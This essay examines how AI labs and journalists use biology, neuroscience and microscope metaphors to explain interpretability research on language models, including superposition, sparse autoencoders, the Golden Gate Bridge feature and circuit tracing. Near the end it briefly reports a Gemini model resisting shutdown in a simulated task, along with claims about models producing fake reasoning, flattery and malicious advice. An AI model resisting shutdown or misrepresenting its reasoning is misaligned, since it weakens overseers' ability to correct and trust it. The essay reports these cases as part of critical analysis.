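# Biology, neuroscience and microscope metaphors in AI labs' explanations of language models

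## Features, circuits and steering: what interpretability researchers work with

AI companies often explain the inner workings of their language models to the public in terms from biology, neuroscience and microscopy. They talk about mapping a model's mind, drawing its wiring diagram and building a microscope for AI. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, compares the researchers' task to that of biologists studying the complex organisms produced by evolution, and their tools to the microscope that first made cells visible.

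"Microscope" suggests direct sight, "mind" suggests something that thinks, and "map" suggests that somebody has surveyed most of the ground. Judging whether these suggestions are fair requires knowing something about what the researchers work with, which is mostly long lists of numbers. Their field, mechanistic interpretability, exists because nobody designs the inner workings of a language model. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design only the training process and in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

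### From text to activations to the next word

A language model takes in text and scores every possible continuation. Nearly all current chatbots use a design called the transformer. It cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a list of numbers, typically thousands long. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from them and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one token, usually a high-scoring one, appends it to the text and starts again. After "The Golden Gate Bridge is in San", the token "Francisco" should score very high.

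The layers come in two types. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at each position (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). In the bridge sentence, an attention layer might copy information about the bridge to the position of "San", where an MLP could use it to raise the score for "Francisco".

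An MLP consists of many small units called neurons, a term borrowed long ago from neuroscience. Each neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which in the most basic case replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a single number called an activation, a term that also covers any other number the model computes while processing a text. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next, while the activations change with each text.

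A developer can print every activation of every neuron in a language model, but the printout is useless because it doesn't show what the numbers mean.

### Why single neurons are hard to interpret

When researchers try to interpret a neuron by collecting the texts on which it is most active, they often find that the texts have little in common. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, studied a very small language model with 512 neurons and found one that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages that browsers send to web servers. In an older image model, a single neuron responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

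The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. The activations of three neurons can be pictured as an arrow in three-dimensional space, and a concept as a direction in which the arrow can point. At most three directions in that space can be at right angles to one another. If the angles only need to be close to right angles, far more directions fit, and the number that fit grows very quickly as the number of dimensions rises.

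Features that share neurons can interfere with each other. Suppose that in a three-neuron layer the direction for "Golden Gate Bridge" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the direction for "contract law" is (−0.6, 0.8, 0). A text about the bridge, at strength 5, produces the activations (3, 4, 0). A later part of the network that detects contract law multiplies the matching entries and adds them up, which gives −0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 1.4. The text contains no contract law, so the 1.4 is noise. If the network subtracts 1.5 and replaces negative results with zero, the noise disappears. The middle neuron is still active for both bridges and contracts, so someone who looks at it alone will find it baffling.

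Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can lead a network to store more features than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to compress five made-up features into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, and so seldom occurred together, the network stored extra ones at other angles. A version without the step that zeroes negative numbers never stored extra features.

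Elhage and colleagues called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and in late 2026 the question is open again. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the early image model. He says flaws in the model's architecture overloaded its later layers, and weak tools made the result look worse than it was. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) then tested an open language model with 35 billion parameters. They set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied to zero at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main role, though some were polysemantic.

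Researchers disagree partly about what to look at. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what a neuron adds to the output instead of what activates it. One neuron is active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it adds the token "John" both times. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Inneratom-ai (2026) argued against the optimists in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which ran the sparsity test on 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

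Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes the middle position that the residual stream has superposition-like packing but the MLP neurons do not. If she is right, there is still reason to use special tools on the residual stream, where the Golden Gate Bridge feature was found, but less reason to replace MLP neurons with a substitute, as the newer circuit diagrams do.

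### The sparse autoencoder

If concepts are directions spread over many neurons, somebody has to find the directions. The standard tool since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very long list. Bricken and colleagues state the idea in one line:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

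Here **x** is the list of activations at one point in the text, **b** is a fixed offset called the bias, each **d**ᵢ is the direction of a feature, and *f*ᵢ is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that feature is present. On any given text, nearly all the *f*ᵢ should be zero.

Take the three-neuron layer again, with a bias of (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and a list of four features:

| Feature | Direction | Strength on this text |
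|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 |
| San Francisco | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 2 |
| Chocolate | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0 |
| Contract law | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0 |

Suppose the model's real activations are (3.2, 5.3, 1.6). The bridge feature contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0), and the San Francisco feature contributes 2 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (0, 1.2, 1.6). With the bias, the total is (3.1, 5.3, 1.7). This is close to the original, off by 0.1 in two places, and a person can read "bridge 5, San Francisco 2".

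In practice, researchers produce the table by training. They start with random directions and adjust them over a huge number of examples to minimize the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths. In the example, the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 and the strengths add up to 7. The error term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the penalty keeps the network from using a little of every direction, which would be accurate but unreadable. Neither term refers to bridges or any other concept, so people must work out afterwards what, if anything, each direction means.

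A feature is a pattern of activations that an analysis method has found and that tends to appear together with a concept people can recognise. Researchers acknowledge that this definition is loose. Elhage and colleagues weighed three candidate definitions and declined to commit to one. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are actually composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact. The method's settings also affect which features it finds. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the same model, with lists of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. The single San Francisco feature in the shortest list split into two in the middle list and eleven in the longest. The training text matters too. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general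 text mostly lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The most famous feature is number 31,164,353 on the longest of those lists. Templeton and colleagues trained the autoencoder on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They could look up the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and for this one the top passages all mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. They included directions for tourists, a comparison with another bridge of similar colour, and a line of film dialogue.

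A label guessed from a handful of top examples can easily be wrong, so Templeton and colleagues checked the one for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. They drew roughly 1,000 passages on which the feature was active, at all strengths, and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well each one fitted the label. The scale ran from 0, for a feature irrelevant to the passage, to 3, for a feature that cleanly identifies the highlighted text. Passages with strong activations fitted the label very well, but weak activations extended to passages about other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments. The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, even though the autoencoder had trained only on text.

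That check starts from the feature and looks at the text. The opposite check, whether the feature is active whenever a text is about the bridge, is harder, and Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to run it at scale. As a basic test, they used the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several other languages, after removing any English in parentheses. This feature had the highest average activation of any feature in every language tested. In its announcement of the work, Anthropic also listed features with nearby directions for related subjects: Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors basketball team, the 1906 earthquake and Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*.

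So far the evidence is only correlational. To find out whether the feature affects the output, researchers change its strength inside the original model while it runs and observe what happens. This is called an intervention, or steering when the aim is to push the model's behaviour in some direction. Templeton and colleagues fixed the bridge feature at ten times the highest value they had recorded for it. In the three-neuron example, a text about chocolate might have the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.7). If the bridge feature's highest recorded value is 5, fixing it at 50 adds 50 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) and gives (30.9, 40.1, 0.7). The original activations are still part of the total, but the bridge feature's contribution is much larger.

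The unaltered model, when asked about its physical form, would answer that it was an AI model and had none. The model with the feature amplified replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Anthropic put this altered model online for 24 hours in May 2024. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* announcement describes how it suggested spending $10 on the toll to drive across the bridge and wrote a love story about a car longing to cross a bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) posted one of its recipes, which ends with warm chocolate poured over the bridge, and the on-screen warning not to expect "reasonable" answers.

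The demonstration was funny, but it is also decent evidence. Templeton and colleagues had chosen the label only from texts on which the feature was active, and it correctly predicted the effect of steering in conversations where the feature had been inactive. They neither prompted the model to play a bridge nor retrained it. But ten times the maximum is well beyond any strength recorded on ordinary text. The experiment shows that pushing the activations in this direction pushes the output towards the bridge. It is weaker evidence of what the model does with the feature at normal strength, and it does not rule out that information about the bridge is also represented elsewhere in the model.

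### From features to circuits

A list of features doesn't show how the model gets from one feature to the next and from there to an answer. Researchers use the term "circuit" for a set of features that influence one another and together produce part of an answer. Most of the biological language has developed around a multi-stage method for finding circuits, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

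Circuit tracing starts with a different kind of dictionary, called a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the activations at one place in the model, while a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input and so imitates a step of the computation. In Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. A concept that persists through ten layers can then appear as a single feature instead of ten near-copies. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features.

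Next, researchers replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder's features. The result, called the replacement model, is a more readable approximation that they study instead of the original. It often predicts a different next token, but researchers can make the two models agree on a single chosen prompt. They record the original's attention patterns on that prompt and hold them fixed in the replacement. Wherever the replacement's numbers still differ from the original's, they add a correction called an error node. This "local" replacement model gives exactly the original's output on that one prompt, but it may compute that output differently, and nobody can interpret the error nodes.

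With attention held fixed, the influence of one feature on another is the strength of the first feature times the weight of the connection between them. If a feature for the word "digital" has strength 4 and its connection to a feature for "say a word starting with D" has weight 0.5, it contributes 2. If two other features contribute 1.5 and −0.5, the total input is 3, and each part can be traced to a specific feature. An attribution graph shows these contributions for a whole prompt, with features as points and contributions as arrows.

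The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A pruning program keeps the points that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of points to a tenth and reduces the behaviour that the graph accounts for by about a fifth. Hundreds of points and tens of thousands of arrows can remain. Researchers then group features with similar meanings by hand and draw a small diagram of the groups, which is what most readers see.

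Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names an invented organisation, and it correctly continued with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features for saying that word's first letter in the right position, and the paths meet in a feature for saying "DAG". "National" plays little part in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it affected the output by directing the model's attention, which the method takes as given and does not explain. Kamath and colleagues have since extended the graphs to explain part of how attention works.

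Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses about the original model and test these by intervention. They suppress a group of features in the original model, or insert a group taken from another prompt, and compare the result with what the graph predicts. They fix their labels and groupings before they measure. Their technique holds certain activations in place, which guarantees that part of the prediction comes true, so they give most weight to changes in what the model finally writes.

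Other groups have rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma, Llama and Qwen, according to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts such graphs. Anthropic has partly moved to other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces lists of features with ordinary sentences. One model describes an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from its long-standing aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable parts to work with nearer uses in safety.

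### How a metaphor works

Linguists describe a metaphor as a transfer from a source to a target. The source is the familiar thing whose vocabulary the speaker borrows, here a microscope, and the target is the thing the speaker wants to describe, here a method for analysing a model. Listeners apply some of what they know about the source to the target, and the speaker seldom says how much of it applies.

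In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), the philosopher Mary Hesse developed a way to ask how much of an analogy holds. Her standard example was the physicists' model of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. The properties that gas molecules share with the balls, such as moving and colliding, make up the positive analogy. Properties that molecules lack, such as colour and shine, make up the negative analogy. It is not yet known whether molecules share the remaining properties, which she called the neutral analogy. Hesse thought that a model is useful in research because its neutral analogy suggests new things to test.

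The comparison of features with cells divides fairly well into positive, negative and neutral parts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues propose the comparison, but warn in a footnote against taking it too literally. The positive part is that cells and features are both small, interacting parts of a large whole, and both came into view with a new tool. The negative part, given in the footnote, is that cells are well defined and features are "fuzzy". For example, one San Francisco feature becomes eleven when the list of features gets longer. The neutral part is whether features are the basic units of a model's computation, as cells are of a body. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, and the researchers behind the recent work on neurons are in effect betting that the analogy fails here.

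Hesse was thinking of scientists, who know the target well enough to keep the three groups apart. Someone who has used a microscope at school but has never seen an attribution graph knows only the source, and has little choice but to use it to guess what the target is like.

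## The wording of the labs' explainers and of the press

Specialists read the microscope comparison before the public did. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that studying neural networks one neuron at a time might start a new field, as the microscope started cell biology. All six authors worked at OpenAI, and they wrote for other machine-learning researchers, who could judge how far a network resembles living tissue.

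### Cells and microscopes at OpenAI

The team studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Their best-supported finding was a family of neurons that respond to curves, each most strongly to curves at a different orientation. One of their seven arguments for it was that when they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation started. They also built a curve detector by hand, setting every weight according to their account of how the trained one works, and it behaved much like the trained one.

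Olah and colleagues borrowed the form of their larger argument from cell theory. In 1839 the physiologist Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells. Two are still in the textbooks, but the third, that cells form somewhat as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues made three claims of their own: features are the basic units of a neural network, connections join them into circuits, and similar features and circuits turn up in different networks. They called these claims "deliberately speculative" and cited Schwann's mistake as a precedent, arguing that a bold idea can be worth stating clearly even if it turns out to be false. They admitted that they had only anecdotal evidence for the similarity between networks. Most of the warnings, including the statement that the team had "only scratched the surface" of a single vision model, come before the first detailed finding.

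The comparison also helped them work out what could go wrong, which is the use that Hesse saw in analogies. If every species had completely different cells, they wrote, it might make little sense to study cells in general. Likewise, if every network had its own features, researchers would have to choose a few important networks and hope that these stopped changing.

In their closing paragraphs, Olah and colleagues used the microscope to defend interpretability against the impression that it is unscientific. They wrote that microscopes made little difference to science for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published his drawings, and that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. This history is weak evidence that interpretability is at a similar turning point, because people remember the instruments that led to discoveries and forget the rest.

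Some of the same researchers also used the name for OpenAI's *Microscope*, a website with pictures for every significant neuron in several vision models. Its makers compared these models to biologists' "model organisms", the few species that laboratories study in detail. If one researcher claims that a neuron detects cars, others can open its page within seconds and see whether they agree. But many of the pictures are artificial images that software has adjusted until the neuron responds strongly, so visitors see the output of an analysis, which still needs interpreting.

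### Mapping a mind

Olah left OpenAI to help found Anthropic, where his team turned to language models. In May 2024 Anthropic told the public about the Golden Gate Bridge feature and millions of others in an article called *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. Despite its title, the article doesn't use the word "mind" in its main text. It uses "thinking" once, in quotation marks, and doesn't mention brains or microscopes. Its comparisons are mostly to familiar things. Neurons combine into features as letters combine into words, and moving from a toy model to Claude was like moving from a backyard bottle rocket to a Saturn V.

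The word "map" fits one part of the article. Anthropic measured a kind of distance between features based on the neurons they share, and a diagram based on such distances puts related ideas close together. Features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the phrase "catch-22" appear near a feature for inner conflict. Anthropic described the whole result as "a rough conceptual map" of the model's internal states halfway through its computation, but the title leaves out those qualifications.

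People also expect a map to cover most of a territory or to leave unexplored areas blank. In its first paragraph, Anthropic reported "a significant advance" and "the first ever detailed look" inside a modern commercial model. It said only at the end, some twenty paragraphs later, that the features it had found were a small subset of the concepts the model had learned, and that finding them all with the same technique would take far more computing power than training the model had. It added that a list of features doesn't explain how the model uses them.

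Anthropic put one warning where readers need it, right after describing a feature for sycophantic praise. It explained that the feature's presence means only that Claude could flatter people, not that it will. A link at the foot of the page leads to a policy memo with the same title, so the title's wording reached policymakers too.

Two months later, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, hundreds of free sparse autoencoders for its small open Gemma 2 models, and said that researchers use such autoencoders as "a kind of 'microscope'". In *Gemma Scope* (2024), a demonstration for newcomers, the company's interpretability team explained that the inner workings of language models are a mystery because the models are "grown, not designed".

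### A brain scan with an audit trail

Anthropic also wrote about the Golden Gate research in *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for companies that might buy its models. The sheet is undated, but it describes Golden Gate Claude in the past tense, so Anthropic must have written it after May 2024. Early in the sheet, the company wrote that nobody understands how language models work, much as neuroscientists are nowhere near "fully cracking" the code of the human brain. It then compared its method of finding features to MRI scans and to EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp.

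Near the start of the sheet, Anthropic told customers that it could work out what models are "thinking" only "to some limited degree", and near the end it said that the research was in its early stages and needed a lot of work before it would be practical. But it left out the earlier admission that the features are a small subset, so customers read of "many millions of features" without learning that most of the model's concepts were probably missing from the list.

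The sheet's largest promise is in its section on regulation, where Anthropic wrote that this kind of research could offer "an audit trail" with which people could retrace how a model reached a given answer, and named financial services as an industry that would need one. In accounting, an audit trail is a record of the steps behind a figure, which an inspector can follow back to the original receipts. The method in the sheet lists the concepts active at one point in the model, not the steps that led to an output, and Anthropic had said in its public article that such a list leaves open how the model uses those concepts. Circuit tracing later came closer to an audit trail, but an attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how the original model produced its output.

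### The AI microscope

Anthropic presented circuit tracing to the public on 27 March 2025 in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which uses terms from the life sciences throughout. The company wrote that it took inspiration from neuroscience, which studies "the messy insides of thinking organisms", and was trying to build "a kind of AI microscope". The next paragraph puts both "microscope" and "AI biology" in quotation marks, but a later heading, *A tour of AI biology*, uses the phrase without them.

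Anthropic was also inconsistent in how it used the word "think". In the passage on poetry, it put quotation marks around the verb when it wrote that Claude began "thinking" of rhymes. In the summary of results, it wrote without such marks that Claude "thinks in a conceptual space" that several languages share. The underlying finding can be described without the verb. When researchers asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the same core features for smallness and for opposites were active each time. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

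Anthropic states the method's limits much earlier than it did in 2024, in a separate paragraph between the summary and the tour of the findings. It says that even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, and some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. Understanding the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human effort. The warning is clear and fairly complete, but a reader who skips to the rhyming rabbit will miss it, because Anthropic states most findings in the tour without caveats.

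The article never mentions the replacement model. Anthropic wrote that "we look inside Claude 3.5 Haiku", and its remark about artefacts came closest to explaining that the diagrams describe an approximation. The microscope metaphor makes this omission easy to overlook. People know that a lens can blur or distort, so they will readily accept that an AI microscope has flaws, but they have no reason to suspect that it shows a substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

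Anthropic's other neuroscience comparison is more accurate. Anthropic likened its interventions to experiments in which neuroscientists use electrical or magnetic currents to alter activity in a chosen part of the brain. Its researchers did intervene in the original model, so the two procedures have the same basic steps.

### Microscope AI

The March article also touches on "microscope AI", which is easily confused with an AI microscope, a tool for looking at a model. In microscope AI, people train a model on data about some subject and work out what it has learned so that they can learn about the subject themselves, perhaps without ever using the model for anything else.

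If a network learns to predict heart disease from photographs of the retina, an engineer with an AI microscope might check whether it relies on something irrelevant, such as the make of the camera. A cardiologist interested in microscope AI would ask whether it has found a sign of disease that doctors have missed. Anthropic had the second kind of question in mind when it mentioned medical imaging and genomics, where taking apart a scientific model can reveal something new about the science.

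In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other. These neurons seem to help the network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers had not expected such a feature, and some neuroscientists suggested to them that brains might have it too.

The two projects need different evidence. The engineer needs only an accurate account of the network, but the cardiologist also has to examine patients, because the network may have learned something false, or something true only of the photographs in its training data. Success with an AI microscope therefore does not guarantee a discovery about the world, and a headline about AI "revealing biology" could refer to either project.

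### An MRI for AI

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote *The Urgency of Interpretability* for a wider audience that included governments and other AI companies. He compared the growth of a model to that of a plant or a bacterial colony, and credited his co-founder Olah with the saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He hoped interpretability tools would provide a "brain scan" that could find a wide range of problems in a model, as a doctor uses MRI to diagnose a disease and then follow its treatment.

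Amodei's essay is unclear about whether this MRI exists. At the start it is a goal, a "highly precise and accurate MRI" that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Halfway through, "the MRI of interpretability" is already helping researchers to change models, "almost like zapping a precise part of someone's brain". Later it is a goal again, which Amodei expected the field to reach in five to ten years. The zapping comparison also merges two kinds of machine, since an MRI scanner makes images and stimulating a brain requires different equipment.

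Amodei wrote in the history section that Anthropic had found only a small fraction of the concepts probably present in a medium-sized model. His plainest caveat comes in his advice to governments, where he called the practice of "AI MRI" "nascent and undeveloped" as a reason not to make companies carry out such scans yet. The description was accurate, but it would have helped readers more in the passage where the MRI first appears.

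### From instruments to thoughts

Google DeepMind kept the microscope metaphor but hedged it slightly less. Google DeepMind (2025) dropped the earlier "kind of" and the quotation marks when it released tools for its Gemma 3 models that December. The company wrote that the new version "acts as a microscope" and lets researchers look inside models and "see what they're thinking about". Google's *Gemma Scope* documentation for developers uses nearly the same microscope phrase. The wording is most cautious in the model card, a technical description that comes with the download and is read by the people best able to judge the comparison. It calls *Gemma Scope 2* a microscope "of sorts", although it also compares Google's work on a model's concepts to biologists' work on individual cells.

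Anthropic's wording has shifted further. On its interpretability team's page in 2026, Anthropic describes "mapping the internal mechanisms" of models as its early work. It says it now increasingly tries to understand "how they think and why they behave the way they do", and has techniques for putting the answers in plain language. The titles of its papers and public articles reflect this change.

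| Year | Technical paper | Article for the public |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | *Scaling Monosemanticity: Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet* | *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model* |
| 2025 | *Circuit Tracing: Revealing Computational Graphs in Language Models* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* | *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* |
| 2026 | *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* | *Natural Language Autoencoders: Turning Claude's thoughts into text* |

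The researchers use the term activations in the 2026 paper, but the public title calls them "thoughts". The summary on the team page is blunter, stating that models like Claude "talk in words but think in numbers". In 2024 Anthropic had put quotation marks around "thinking" when referring to much the same thing, the lists of numbers inside a model. Another summary on the page describes a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds "internal thoughts" absent from its output. The article it introduces has "global workspace" in its title, a term that cognitive scientists use in a theory of consciousness. A third summary is more guarded and begins by noting that language models "sometimes act like they have emotions".

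Comparing researchers' methods to microscopes, maps and MRI scanners might mislead readers, but mainly about how clearly researchers can see and how much they have covered. Terms like thoughts and mental workspaces describe the model itself, so they bear directly on whether it is the kind of thing that thinks. The shift towards such terms is partly due to the new method, which produces sentences where the old one produced lists of features. But Anthropic also writes that it trains Claude to "translate its thoughts", which implies a source text that already has meaning, although the source here is a list of numbers.

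### What reporters kept

Journalists were fairly good at passing on the warning that researchers had found only part of what is in a model, but less good at passing on warnings about the limits of what the methods can show.

Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) retells Anthropic's May 2024 article and adds the word "brain". The text below the headline is more careful. It says Anthropic mapped "portions of the 'mind'" of a model, and it calls the neurons "neuron-like 'nodes'". Under the label "Yes, but", Axios reported that the research was expensive, that each model might need its own catalogue and that the features were a fraction of the whole. It also quoted a sentence from the technical paper in which the researchers said they had no estimate of the total number of features and wondered whether counting them was "even the right frame". Anthropic had left that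 doubt out of its own article. Axios did not mention that a list of features does not explain how the model uses them.

VentureBeat ran another headline that week, *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*, which goes on to mention other glimpses into "the mysterious AI brain". VentureBeat, too, told its readers that the research was very early and that Anthropic had identified millions of features, while the largest models might have billions.

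A newsletter for lawyers on JD Supra likened the same work to a CAT scan, though Anthropic's article uses no scan metaphor. The newsletter mentioned the method's limits only in a clause of its last paragraph, which said that "much work remains" before anyone can fully map such models. It then looked ahead to regulation of individual features and to arguments in court about an AI developer's duty of care. Leaving out how incomplete the method is could do harm in those arguments. A CAT scan shows everything in a slice of the body, so a radiologist who overlooks a visible tumour may be negligent. But Anthropic's method had picked up only a minority of the model's concepts, so a developer could search the whole list with great care and still miss a dangerous one.

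The press made the March 2025 findings sound more sinister. In the full headline of *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, VentureBeat wrote that the model "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". Anthropic had written about planning but not about secrecy. For false reasoning, it had borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term "bullshitting" to describe cases in which Claude comes up with any answer without caring whether it is true. Frankfurt distinguished this from lying, since a liar does care what the truth is. Anthropic had encouraged the harsher reading, though, by writing that its researchers caught the model "in the act" of making up "fake reasoning". Joshua Batson, an Anthropic researcher, was much more restrained in the same VentureBeat report, describing the inside of a model as "just a bunch of numbers".

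Some of the biological metaphors came from outside the companies. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) quotes Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, comparing them to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. The comparison is modest because it emphasizes how little the growers know and implies nothing about the quality of anyone's instruments.

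InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior* (January 2026) repeated the microscope metaphor and attributed it to Google. It also said that the tools interpret "Gemini 3 models", but Google made them for Gemma 3, a family of open models with at most 27 billion parameters. Gemini is the name of Google's flagship commercial models.

The fullest press treatment, Will Douglas Heaven's feature "The new biologists", appeared the same month in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026) issue. Heaven wrote that researchers study language models as if they were "city-size xenomorphs", or alien creatures, and compared interpretability tools to brain scans and MRI. He called the idea that models grow or evolve "an apt metaphor". Batson told him the work is "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics.

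Batson also made a contrasting comparison, between Claude and a book. Anthropic had found that Claude seems to use one mechanism to answer that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the statement "Bananas are yellow" is true. If the two conflict, the model may contradict itself. Batson likened this to a book with praise for pizza on one page and for pasta on another. He said it makes no sense to ask what the book really thinks, because "It's a book!" This is probably the most useful metaphor in the feature for readers inclined to imagine a single mind behind Claude's answers.

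The OpenAI researchers in the article compared models to characters more than to organs. Dan Mossing used the phrase "a cartoon villain" for a model that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving malicious advice on other subjects. His team traced such behaviour to ten parts of the model that appeared to represent toxic or sarcastic personas. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used a psychological word to reassure people about his company's Gemini model, which had resisted being switched off in a simulated task. He said it was "just confused" about which instruction mattered more, and that a clearer instruction solved the problem.

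Nanda also raised the point about substitutes that Anthropic had left out in March 2025. According to Heaven, he objected that Anthropic is learning only about "clone models", not the more complicated ones that people use. That goes too far, since researchers also intervene in the original models, as they did for Golden Gate Claude. Heaven also called the clones sparse autoencoders, but he described a second model that answers prompts much like the first, which fits a replacement model better. His readers still learned that the research used a stand-in. The objection comes in the last third of the feature, along with Nanda's view that the attempt to explain models fully has not "gone super well". Near the end, Heaven added that the tools reveal only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside a model.

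Shorter retellings of Heaven's article repeated its comparisons to creatures more than its doubts. TechSpot reported that researchers were treating models "less like software and more like living systems". SBS's *City-Sized Minds* (2026) followed on a business school's website on 9 February. Heaven had written "city-size xenomorphs", and the size referred to the 46 square miles of paper needed to print a medium-sized model's parameters. The only mind mentioned in that part of his article was human, in Mossing's remark that nobody can fully grasp such a model "in a human brain".

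## Arguments for treating language models as biology, and for other comparisons

Researchers who call their work biology base the comparison mainly on how models develop. Evolution's simple rules of variation, inheritance and selection have produced complex structures such as eyes and immune systems. Lindsey and colleagues see the same contrast in language models, where people write a simple training algorithm but the mechanisms it produces "appear to be quite complex".

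### Evolution and growth

Language models are trained with an algorithm called gradient descent. A program gives the network some text, measures the error in its prediction of the next token, and calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would have reduced that error. It adjusts each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process an enormous number of times. Nobody writes rules of grammar or facts about bridges into the network. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) compared the simplicity of gradient descent to that of evolution and wrote that the results have "a kind of biological beauty".

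Evolution and gradient descent are less alike in detail. Mutations happen whether or not they help, whereas gradient descent calculates a useful change to every weight at once. Engineers also choose some features that had to evolve in living things. *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (Olah, 2021) gives the example of repeated body segments in animals. The nearest equivalent in an image network is using the same weights at every position in a picture, which engineers usually build in from the start.

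The comparison with biology has given researchers something to look for. Olah likened the similar features that form in separately trained networks to convergent evolution, such as bats and dolphins evolving echolocation separately. He also noted that the match is imperfect, because bats and dolphins converged on an ability, while networks seem to converge on internal parts, which is more like two species evolving the same chemical.

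The growth argument resembles the evolution argument. In a footnote to his comparison of models with plants, Amodei says that a grower controls the species, the water, the sunlight and the trellis. An AI developer likewise chooses the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms emerge from these. The footnote also names other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail, including economies and snowflakes, and studying a snowflake doesn't require a biologist. The growth argument is a good reason to expect that a model's insides will be hard to predict and that researchers will have to investigate them by experiment, but a much weaker reason to prefer biology to any other experimental science.

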